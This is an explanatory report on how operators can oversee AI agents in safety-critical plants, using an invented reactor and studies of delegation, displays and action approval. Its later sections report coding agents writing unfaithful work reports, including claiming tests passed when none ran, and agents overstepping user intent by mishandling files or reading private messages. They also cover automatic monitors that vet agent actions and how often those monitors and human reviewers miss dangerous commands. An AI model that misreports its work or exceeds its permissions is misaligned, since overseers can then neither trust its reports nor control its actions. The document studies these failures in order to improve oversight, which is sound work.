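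The main drawback of this approach is the effort it takes. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI demands more thought and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Seventeen of the 32 pilots liked recommendations or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. A manager can tell the approach is failing when operators open only the evidence for the first explanation on the list, because they are then treating that explanation as a recommendation. Rising confidence is an unreliable sign of success. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became significantly more confident with a tool that let them explore the AI's evidence, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate.

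### The operator sets goals and limits

An operator can't choose every action of an agent that makes hundreds of adjustments an hour, or direct every move of ten drones at once. Christopher Miller (not the Miller of evaluative AI) and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should delegate to machines the way a coach delegates to a sports team with a playbook. The coach calls a play by name, and the players, who know roughly what it involves, work out the details on the field. An operator can likewise call a named plan and either leave the details to the machine or specify as many as the situation requires.

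In the invented plant, one play might be "raise feed", in which the agent increases the feed by 2 percent, waits for the temperature to settle, checks the pressure and repeats. On a quiet day, the operator gives only the target. With a new catalyst, the operator might also halve the step and tell the agent to pause after each one. Either way, the operator knows what to expect and can compare it with what the reactor does.

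The nearest experiment to this is by Shaw and colleagues, and is described in *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator. Students controlled three simulated drones. Some flew them entirely by hand, some could also start scripts that carried out a task such as targeting, and some could choose full autonomy as well. The more options students had, the better they tracked their targets. When something happened that the automation couldn't handle, students who had automation took over the affected part by hand and automated more of the rest. This was sensible, but they didn't deal with these events significantly better than the students without automation. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing from the benefit of having automation at all.

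Emergency services are now trying delegation with agents built on language models. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) draws on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. One operator sets the aim and constraints for a whole fleet, and can still inspect, redirect or take over a single drone. The operator might type "Return all drones to base at 18:00", or ask for a search along the eastern tree line. Language-model agents break the request into smaller tasks, conventional software calculates positions and flight paths, and the operator previews the result before anything flies.

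Participants wanted drones that could carry on without constant attention but that they could still understand, constrain and override. Merritt and colleagues have used the prototype to control real ground and air vehicles. Their position paper reports no measurements of how much operators knew or how well they stepped in, so it shows that such delegation is feasible but not that it keeps people engaged.

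A European research programme has the same aim for power grids, railways and air traffic. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, want the person to be a "director" who instructs one or more agents, which then divide up the subtasks. They argue that directing, unlike supervising, holds people's interest and keeps them aware of the situation. That is plausible, but the programme hasn't yet shown it. Its official progress report to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 measures and 12 scenarios for evaluating the systems but gives no results on operators' performance.

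A delegated agent can stay within a badly chosen limit and still do harm. In the invented accident, a minimum cooling flow would have stopped the reactor agent, but a tighter temperature limit would not have. Setting goals also takes only a few minutes, and the operator may then have nothing to do. Operators who call the same play with the same default limits every shift, or who can't say which limits are in force, are no longer directing the agent.

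### Tasks move between the operator and the agent

The division of work described so far stays fixed during a shift, but it can also change from one hour to the next. In adaptive automation the system decides when to hand over or take back a task, and in adaptable automation the person decides. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023) complain in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* that researchers use these terms inconsistently. Some call both kinds adaptive.

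The best reason to move tasks between the operator and the automation comes from an experiment on monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulator for three half-hour sessions. Participants did the tracking and fuel management by hand while automation handled engine status, and they had to catch its failures. They caught few in the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes and handed it back. In a second group, only the participants who had been monitoring badly took it over. A control group left the task automated throughout. After the manual period, the first two groups caught significantly more of the automation's failures.

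This is direct evidence for the remedy the reactor operator needs. But the experiment ended 40 minutes after the switch, so the result doesn't show whether ten minutes at the start of a shift would still help at the end.

In a second experiment, reported in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004), people did a control task and a separate gauge-monitoring task at the same time. The researchers automated the control task to a low, intermediate or high degree for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time and left it manual for the rest. People performed the control task best with a low degree of automation. They had the best situational awareness with an intermediate degree, but this didn't improve their performance or reduce their workload. The longer the automation ran, the better they did at the monitoring task. But the low degree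 did not give the best performance when the automation ran for 60 percent of the time, so a designer can't simply combine the two best settings.

A period of manual control will probably take some of the reactor operator's attention away from other screens, so the plant should schedule it when little else is going on.

O'Hara and Higgins also report a study much closer to the invented plant. In 2003 Ryser trained operators on a simulated methanol process. One group worked mostly by hand, one mostly with high automation, and one with different levels in different trials. The third group came to understand the automation's role best. The level never changed during a trial, so the result supports giving operators experience with different levels more than it supports switching levels mid-task.

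Someone also has to decide when to switch. Experimental systems have switched in response to falling performance, the number of tasks waiting, and signs of strain in brain activity, heart rate or eye movements. In the most careful test of timing that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Sebok and colleagues gave people help with a tracking task whenever brain recordings suggested that their workload was rising. A control group that received help on the same schedule, regardless of its own workload, did worse, so the benefit came from the timing and not just the amount of help.

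Most of this research tries to relieve overloaded people. The reactor operator may be busy with permits and phone calls, but has too little hands-on work with the reactor. A system that took over more work at busy times would make that worse. A better trigger for this operator would be the time since he or she last moved the cooling valve.

An agent could also call on the operator when it is unsure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes an assistant, proposed by Marot and colleagues, that alerts power-grid operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low. The warning gives operators time to understand the situation. It would not have helped in the invented accident, and neither would any other escalation that relies on the agent's own judgement.

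Automatic switching surprises people, which is a serious drawback. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi switched students between playing Tetris by hand and playing it with an automatic aid. Switches in either direction disrupted the players' thinking. The switches followed a timetable, so they may have come at bad moments. But Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching also harmed performance when people were already very busy, which is when many adaptive systems would switch. Taylor and colleagues suggest a short delay, so that the system doesn't react to a passing change. A delay prevents some needless switches but doesn't make the remaining ones less sudden for the operator.

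Letting the operator choose the level of automation avoids surprising them with automatic changes. Kidwell and colleagues found that people supervising several simulated vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves than when the system chose it, though their workload was higher. In a robot-arm experiment by Li and colleagues, participants preferred to command the changes themselves, partly because automatic changes sometimes confused them.

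But people don't always use this freedom well. The 14 studies that Saghafian and colleagues reviewed generally found that operators had better awareness and more trust when they decided, but that overall performance in normal conditions was better when the system decided. Operators tended to change the settings as little as possible. They could also notice too late that they needed help, or be too busy to choose a suitable level.

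The sensible compromise is for the system to propose a switch and the operator to choose when to make it. Li and colleagues got their best results from a similar arrangement, in which the operator could command changes and override automatic ones. The nuclear industry has been more cautious, and O'Hara and Higgins found that all the systems in development for new plants switched only at the operator's command.

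Records of the switches will show whether the arrangement is working. If operators always put off their turn at controlling the valve, the automation is not adaptable in practice. If they reverse the system's switches within a minute or two, the system is switching at the wrong times. The switching has become a hazard if anyone in the control room has to ask who is moving the valve.

### The operator and the agent work on the same task

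Handing over a whole task is often more than the operator needs. For example, the operator may think that an agent's plan is sound except for its third step. Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design for this kind of work. For each step of a job, the designer asks how the operator and agent could help each other, even if one could do it alone. Each then has to be able to see what the other is doing (observability), predict what it will do next (predictability) and change its course (directability). The first two depend heavily on the displays.

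In the reactor, the operator might change one step of the agent's cooling plan. The agent would recalculate the remaining steps and warn that the pressure will now come close to its limit. The agent can also suggest changes to what the operator is doing, such as a slower rate if the operator starts opening the valve too fast.

Rail dispatching illustrates the difference between taking an active part and approving recommendations. On busy German lines, the dispatcher accepts or rejects what the AI recommends, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. In the joint mode that Mussi and colleagues describe, dispatcher and AI both follow the traffic, and either can propose a new schedule for the other to check. A dispatcher could suggest holding a freight train one station earlier, and the AI would work out which trains would be delayed.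 The dispatcher may also know things that the system doesn't. Railways are a fairly safe place to try the joint mode because the signalling works independently of the rescheduling system, so a poor schedule can delay trains but can't put two of them on a collision course. A reactor has no such separation unless someone builds it, which is another reason for the independent trip.

Mussi and colleagues go further and want both the human and the AI to learn from working together, which they call co-learning. In their air-traffic case, the AI displays ways of dividing the airspace into sectors, and the supervisor changes or rejects them. The AI learns from the record of these exchanges, while the supervisor learns what the AI does well and badly. They admit that real examples are still rare. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about training agents on tired people's approvals also applies here,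 so the programme would have to check supervisors' decisions against their outcomes before training on them.

Evidence about shared control of a single task comes mainly from simpler machines. O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulator experiment in which Itoh and Inagaki tested three ways to help skilled drivers avoid hitting a passing car: sounding an alert, stiffening the steering wheel against the dangerous move, and overriding the driver to steer the car. Overriding worked best, and the stiffer wheel did about as well as the alert. Drivers considered all three acceptable but liked the override least. This suggests that a system that only resists a person's action may be too weak when there are only seconds to spare. The experiment didn't measure whether sharing control kept drivers more aware.

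Sharing a task also blurs responsibility. The operator may assume the agent has checked the pressure, while the agent treats the operator's silence as agreement. If the log shows the two repeatedly reversing each other's changes, they may be working from different information or towards different goals, and somebody should find out which.

### Busywork and lost time

One objection to giving operators an active part is that the agent could do the work itself, and operators will see through tasks invented to keep them awake. Mussi and colleagues take this objection seriously. They argue that the tasks must add up to a job that makes sense, and that the person must be able to see what each task is for as well as be good at it.

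A designer can tell real work from busywork by asking what would happen if the operator did the task badly. Copying a reading wrongly into a log that nobody uses has no effect, so that task is busywork. Setting the cooling valve is real work, even though the agent could do it, because the reactor gets warmer if the operator sets it wrongly. The participants who took over the engine task for ten minutes benefited even though a machine could have done it. The objection still holds for made-up checks, quizzes in the middle of a shift and buttons that operators press to prove they are awake.

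The loss of speed is harder to dismiss. Neither the pilots nor the house-price judges lost time by working without recommendations, but both experiments compared people with other people, and an agent acting alone would often be faster than any of them. To decide whether this matters, designers can use a calculation from power-grid engineering. The last time to decide is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose the reactor will reach its trip temperature in 20 minutes and extra cooling takes 8 minutes to work. Someone must decide within 12 minutes. If the slowest operators need 7, they can make the decision themselves without reducing safety. If a different fault leaves only 4 minutes to decide, the agent or the trip has to act, and the operator's active part has to come beforehand or afterwards.

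### The reactor operator's hour

The table shows how the invented plant might combine the four approaches in an hour that includes a feed increase.

| Minutes | The operator | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Sets the output target and the limits on temperature, pressure and cooling flow. | Drafts a plan and points out any limit that conflicts with the target. |
| 5–20 | Deals with permits and phone calls. | Makes small cooling corrections within its band. |
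| 20–30 | Adjusts the cooling by hand, at a time he or she chose. | Leaves the valve alone and warns if a reading nears its limit. |
| 30–40 | Chooses the larger cooling change that the extra feed will need. | Gives the evidence for and against each setting, and names the instruments it comes from. |
| 40–55 | Follows the feed increase and changes its steps where necessary. | Carries out the steps, recalculates after each change and proposes alternatives. |
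| 55–60 | Compares the hour with the plan and tells the agent about any maintenance. | Resumes the small corrections. |

Now suppose the temperature sensor has been fouling since the previous shift. At minute 20 the operator takes over the valve and finds it further closed than it was at the same feed rate yesterday. When the operator opens it a little, the pressure falls but the displayed temperature hardly moves. The operator asks the agent for the evidence that the sensor is reading low. The agent lists the pressure and the cooling flow as evidence for this and the steady temperature as evidence against it, and adds that the temperature reading comes from the sensor in question. The operator sends the technician and cancels the feed increase.

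The schedule would not catch every problem. If the sensor failed suddenly at minute 31, the operator might not handle the valve again for almost an hour. Until then, safety would depend on the rule that stops the agent from cutting the cooling when pressure and temperature disagree, with the trip as a backup.

This schedule also takes staff time. The operator spends 45 minutes of this hour on the reactor, and 20 minutes of an hour without a feed increase or a large cooling change. Three such reactors would fill even the quieter hours, leaving no time for permits or phone calls. A company that bought the agent so that one operator could run four reactors therefore could not use this schedule. It could reduce the manual period to once a shift, but would have to find out for itself how long the benefit lasts.

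## Showing the operator what the agent is doing and will do next

An operator who returns to the reactor after fifteen minutes of permits and phone calls has to find out what the agent did, why, and what it will do next. Automation transparency is how well a display shows the operator these things. More information doesn't guarantee transparency. In the invented accident, the rising pressure was already on a screen, but nothing connected it with the temperature or the cooling flow.

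### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues used Endsley's three levels of situational awareness to model what an agent's display should show. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes their model, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 the outcomes it predicts. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) gives an everyday example of each level: an alert that the agent has an error, a driving assistant that explains how it is adapting to bad weather, and a cleaning robot that projects its future path.

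For the invented reactor, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| 1. Current state and actions | Cooling flow is 2 kg/s, down from 6 kg/s last week. The agent will close the valve slightly in four minutes. |
| 2. Reasons and constraints | The temperature reading is just below target. It comes from one sensor. The agent can't reduce the flow below 1.8 kg/s. |
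| 3. Expected outcome and uncertainty | The reading should return to target within ten minutes and the pressure should stay level. The agent has not compared the sensor with another instrument. |

The operator can check the third row against what happens next. If the pressure rises when the agent predicted it would stay level, the agent has misunderstood the reactor, even if the pressure is still far from its alarm limit.

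The display also has to show what the agent is uncertain about. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the state of the world, about the consequences of an action and about the agent's own reasoning. If a valve change is labelled "90 percent confident", the operator can't tell whether the figure refers to the temperature reading or to the valve's effect on the temperature.

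Mercado and colleagues tested the model in 2016 with a simulated military task. Participants directed unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air, and an agent proposed two plans for each mission. One display showed the basic plans, another added the agent's reasons, and a third also added its predictions and uncertainty. Participants handled eight missions with each display, and the agent's preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight. According to a review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), these participants were better at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones when the display was more transparent, and their workload did not rise.

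Chen and colleagues report that performance consistently improved as transparency increased across their studies. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the same research and were unconvinced, because performance did not always improve from one level to the next and the few effects on situational awareness were small. Mercado's team reported no measure of awareness. Different research teams also put the same kind of information at different levels. The model is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting how well an operator will do.

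### Judging the agent by the heat balance

A display that relies on the agent's own account can mislead the operator even if it is complete at all three levels. In the invented accident, the agent's reasons and predictions depended on the false temperature reading.

Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed, avoids this dependence on the agent. The designer works out which physical laws and limits govern the process and draws them on the screen, so that the operator can see when the readings don't fit together. This can expose a fault that nobody anticipated, because the fault disturbs a physical relationship even if no alarm exists for it.

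For the reactor, the relationship to draw is the heat balance. While the temperature is nearly steady, the cooling water must remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it. With invented figures, and ignoring small losses:

heat produced (kW) = feed (kg/s) × 630

heat removed (kW) = water flow (kg/s) × 4.2 × (water temperature out − water temperature in)

heat removed (kW) = 6.3 × (reactor temperature − average water temperature)

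The 630 is the heat, in kilojoules, that each kilogram of feed releases. The 4.2 is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, and the 6.3 describes how readily heat passes through the cooling surface. The third equation lets the display calculate the reactor's temperature without using the reactor's own sensor.

| | Last week | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0.4 kg/s | 0.4 kg/s |
| Heat produced | 252 kW | 252 kW |
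| Water flow | 6 kg/s | 2 kg/s |
| Water temperature, in and out | 20 °C, 30 °C | 20 °C, 50 °C |
| Heat removed | 252 kW | 252 kW |
| Reactor temperature from the heat balance | 65 °C | 75 °C |
| Reactor temperature from the sensor | 65 °C | 65 °C |

The water is still carrying away 252 kW despite its lower flow. An operator who noticed only the flow might wrongly suppose that the reaction had slowed and needed less cooling. Unless someone has just cleaned the cooling surface, only a hotter reactor could pass that much heat to a third as much water. The operator can therefore conclude, without asking the agent, that the sensor is probably reading about ten degrees low.

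The same display can mark the most heat the cooling system could remove with the valve fully open. When the agent proposes a higher feed, the operator sees how close heat production would come to that limit, whatever reasons the agent gives.

The method has drawbacks. Engineers have to model the process, operators have to learn to read the display, and a faulty flow meter would make the calculated temperature wrong. Evidence from realistic settings is also limited. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested such displays with licensed nuclear operators in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, and named the shortage of representative studies as one obstacle to the industry adopting them.

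### Transparent automation in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators have also tested displays that show what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two covered the automation of individual components, such as controllers that regulate a temperature and interlocks that block unsafe actions. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and extra screens let operators follow controllers and automatic programs in detail. Some crews also received verbal messages about what the automation was doing.

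In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators using these displays responded faster to disturbances, detected deviations better, reached goals more successfully and had a lower workload. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. The operators rated their own awareness, so part of this gain may have been greater confidence.

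In the third experiment, the automation started up the plant and carried out the procedures itself, as an AI agent might. Some crews had two additional displays showing its past, current and upcoming actions and any alerts. The others had to infer what it was doing from the plant's readings. The displays made no difference to workload, awareness or success in reaching goals, but crews who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked the system's information less.

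Skraaning and colleagues interpret this as overload and distraction from the main task, which is plausible because the information was on separate screens. But the third experiment also used a different kind of automation. The experiment came from the 2009 study that later featured in the dispute over degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning note that its operators had no experience of automation that controlled a whole plant. The experiments therefore can't show which difference mattered. The cautious choice for the reactor is to show the agent's actions beside the valve on the process display rather than on a separate screen.

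Meta-analyses have also had mixed results. In one, Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed (reported in Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*). Sargent's team also found that transparency made people depend more on the automation, which is harmful when the automation is wrong. In a meta-analysis of ten studies, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average.

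The type of information probably matters more than the amount. Pharmer and colleagues had students steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that recommended the right direction in 28 of 32 cases. When the instructions explained which factors the aid used, students made better use of its advice than in an earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the aid's rules, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit.

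Some automation can stay hidden. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a skidding car. Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots had to counteract a system hidden from them. Designers should hide automation only if the operator will never have to correct it. The reactor agent's operator may have to correct it, so the agent should stay visible.

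### What agents leave out of their reports

The nuclear displays showed what the automation had done, using signals that engineers had chosen. An agent built on a language model usually writes its own report of its work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of real programming sessions from a collection of 5,851. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

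A summary has to leave things out, so that figure alone doesn't show that the reports were inadequate. But a language model that read only the report could reconstruct just a fifth of the work. Reports were also almost as complete in sessions where a developer later had to change the agent's code as in other sessions, so an incomplete report was not a useful sign that the code would need changing.

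When an agent abandoned its plan, the steps in its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Reports matched what the agent had done when it kept to its plan. This comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it covers the order of the work, not whether the result was right. Manual checks found more obvious errors, such as a report that all tests had passed when the agent had only searched the test files and never run a test.

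*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents can complete a task and still misdescribe what they observed or produced.

Giving the operator the whole record isn't a solution. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites several studies in which more detail made an agent's behaviour harder to understand. *AgentGUI* (2026) notes that language models also struggle with raw records and found only a small fraction of the errors in them on a 2025 benchmark. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen describes plans that run to hundreds of confidently worded lines, with the one dangerous step somewhere after line 100. He thinks this is probably the worst possible interface for someone who has to catch rare errors.

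These studies concern software and web tasks. A reactor agent's log should be easier to check, because the agent has few kinds of action and instruments can measure valve positions.

### Explanations that look reasonable

People can also read an accurate explanation and draw the wrong conclusion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

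The second study compared three summaries of finished work. Participants recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants used each summary on different tasks, so this ranking is tentative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

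For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it (g = −0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a reason for caution about judging a display by how much its users like it.

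The invented agent's explanation, that it cut the cooling because the temperature was below target, is just as reasonable. A list of its assumptions would have included "the temperature sensor is accurate", with a note that nobody had checked, and the operator would have had something specific to investigate.

### A display for the reactor agent

The reactor display should begin with a view of the process that doesn't depend on the agent. Conventional software calculates the heat balance from the instruments and shows it beside the pressure, always in the same place. *When Interfaces Adapt* (Öberg, 2026) draws on interviews with eight oil and gas operators about displays that AI rearranges to suit the situation. Öberg concluded that such changes should be limited and predictable, but has not yet tested the resulting principles in a working display.

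The agent's summary comes next, and software checks it against the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an action, such as "reduced the cooling", to the action itself, and each claim about an outcome, such as "the process is stable", to whatever verified it. If the agent never compared the pressure with the temperature, the display marks the claim that the process is stable as unverified.

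Fixed rules are better than a language model for this check wherever they are adequate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether logs supported each of 99 claims made by the agents. The model accepted 67 percent, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36 percent. A stronger model may be less lenient, but a plant should compare the model's judgments with those of experienced operators before relying on it.

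The display should also show the plan beside the agent's actions, marking planned steps that the agent skipped and actions that it never planned. It should highlight departures that reduce a safety margin, such as an unplanned reduction in the reactor's cooling. Other departures, such as an unplanned pause while the temperature settles, are harmless and don't need an alarm. In the programming sessions, agents abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps on average, and developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards when an agent had strayed further from its plan.

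Finally, the operator needs an alarm when the agent is nearing the limit of what it can adjust. A temperature alarm would stay silent at that point, because the agent keeps the temperature reading on target for as long as it can.

A program outside the agent can instead raise an alarm when the sensor and the heat balance differ by more than two degrees. With the figures above, the alarm would go off before the water flow fell to 4 kg/s, at which point the reactor would be 2.5 degrees hotter than its reading. A second alarm can warn that the flow is nearing its 1.8 kg/s minimum. Engineers would have to set both thresholds from plant data, because operators soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off whenever the river water gets colder.

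### Can better tools solve the oversight problem?

Some developers believe displays like this will largely solve the problem of overseeing agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that users who can see an agent's reasoning will catch its errors early. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) predicts that if agents' activity is visible and recorded, confidence can grow as they prove reliable. The best argument for optimism is that current tools are so poor. In RISE's *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, a researcher at the Swedish institute describes running seven agents in seven terminal windows, and a colleague complains that such windows don't show what each agent is doing or how far it has got. The first two nuclear experiments also show that a better display can make professionals faster and more accurate.

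Good displays are necessary but can't supply everything an operator needs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says operators also need enough time to intervene and a manageable workload. People also differ in how much they gain from the same display. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency led to more accurate use of automation only among people with better control of their attention. Friedrichsen wants much better interfaces but still expects supervisors to need continuous training, because the problems that reach them will increasingly be ones nobody foresaw.

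Alarms can remove some of the need for constant attention. The heat-balance alarm would have caught the fouled sensor while the operator was on the phone. The comparison behind that alarm can also trigger the rule that stops the agent from cutting the cooling, so the operator's attention matters less for that fault. The operator is still needed for faults that the engineers didn't think of. An ecological display can show that something is physically wrong when one occurs, but the operator has to work out the cause and be able to cool the reactor by hand.

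## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Making the agent request approval for every action may not keep the reactor operator in charge. If the invented agent adjusted the cooling every two minutes, it would make 360 requests in a twelve-hour shift, nearly all of them harmless. The operator would probably have approved the harmful ones too. The agent cut the cooling flow from 6 kg/s to 2 kg/s over a week. In steps of 0.05 kg/s, that would take 80 requests, each with the same reasonable explanation that the temperature was slightly below target.

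So many requests would probably cause approval fatigue. The largest body of data on it comes from programming.

### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a manual mode in which it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents.

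The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

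The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that reviews actions before the agent carries them out, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The reactor agent would reach 50 requests after an hour and 40 minutes.

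Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. However, the decline is consistent with older research on software warnings, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. It therefore had a commercial reason to want the check to do well. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest for a check to recognise. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a harder test, in which the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what an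 employee wanted.

The test is good evidence that people give frequent requests little scrutiny, even when they know someone is evaluating them. But the 13.6 percent is not an estimate of what a reactor operator would catch. An operator has a great deal at stake, while the testers had no stake in the code, and a request to raise the feed is easier to understand than a line of code.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

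### Adding a person to an automatic check

A plant could use both an automatic check and a human reviewer. Suppose that agents make 1,000 dangerous requests and the check stops 890. If the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of the remaining 110, or about 15, then about 95 get through.

This calculation assumes that the person is as likely to catch a request that the check missed as any other request. Without that assumption, the share of dangerous requests that get through is

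P(both miss) = P(check misses) × P(person misses, given that the check missed).

The assumption does not hold in Anthropic's own figures. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of these, or about 5 percent. The estimate is uncertain because six is a small number, but even the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, about 11 percent, is below the assumed 13.6 percent. At 5 percent, the person stops about six of the remaining 110 requests instead of 15. The testers probably caught so few because commands that get past the check also look harmless to a person.

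The calculation also assumes that people's attention stays the same once the check is in place. With fewer requests to read, an operator might read each one more carefully, or might become complacent and read less carefully. The testers worked without the check, so the experiment can't show which would happen.

Here too, a second opinion is most useful when it is based on independent information. Anthropic's check receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic says this prevents the agent from persuading the check to approve something. The operator gets independent information from the heat balance and the pressure gauge.

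The designer could also make the reviewer's job much more reasonable by sending them only the requests that the check has flagged. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous requests are among a million in total. In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms. The reviewer would then see about 4,900 requests, 18 percent of them dangerous, instead of a million with 0.1 percent dangerous.

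However, a person who can overrule the check can also approve actions that it correctly stopped. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. In one version, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. Participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time. Most of the seven were fairly mild, so participants may have wanted some of them. But a plant shouldn't let an operator release a blocked action with one click if that action could damage the reactor.

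When Yan's participants had to decide on every action, they blocked 60 percent of those that overstepped, far more than Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants had only 18 requests to read, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions overstepped. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most, but together they suggest that people can review requests reasonably well when there are few of them and many should be refused.

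### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who have completed around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.

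Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. Stepping in could be better supervision, because a person has to notice something to interrupt but can click "approve" without paying attention.

The evidence that experienced users supervise better is thin. Someone who has switched off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some increase in interruptions is inevitable. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*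 points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic's study didn't measure how many harmful actions users stopped in time, so it shows only that people supervise differently as they gain experience.

Relying on a person to interrupt the agent is safer in programming than in a chemical plant. Programmers can test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in a wider sample from Anthropic's customers appeared to be irreversible. In a plant, feed can't be taken out once it has entered a reactor, so an operator who relies on interrupting has to be watching at the right moment.

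Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit if regulators took this advice, but its later experiment supports the conclusion. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a change to a running reactor is surely high-stakes.

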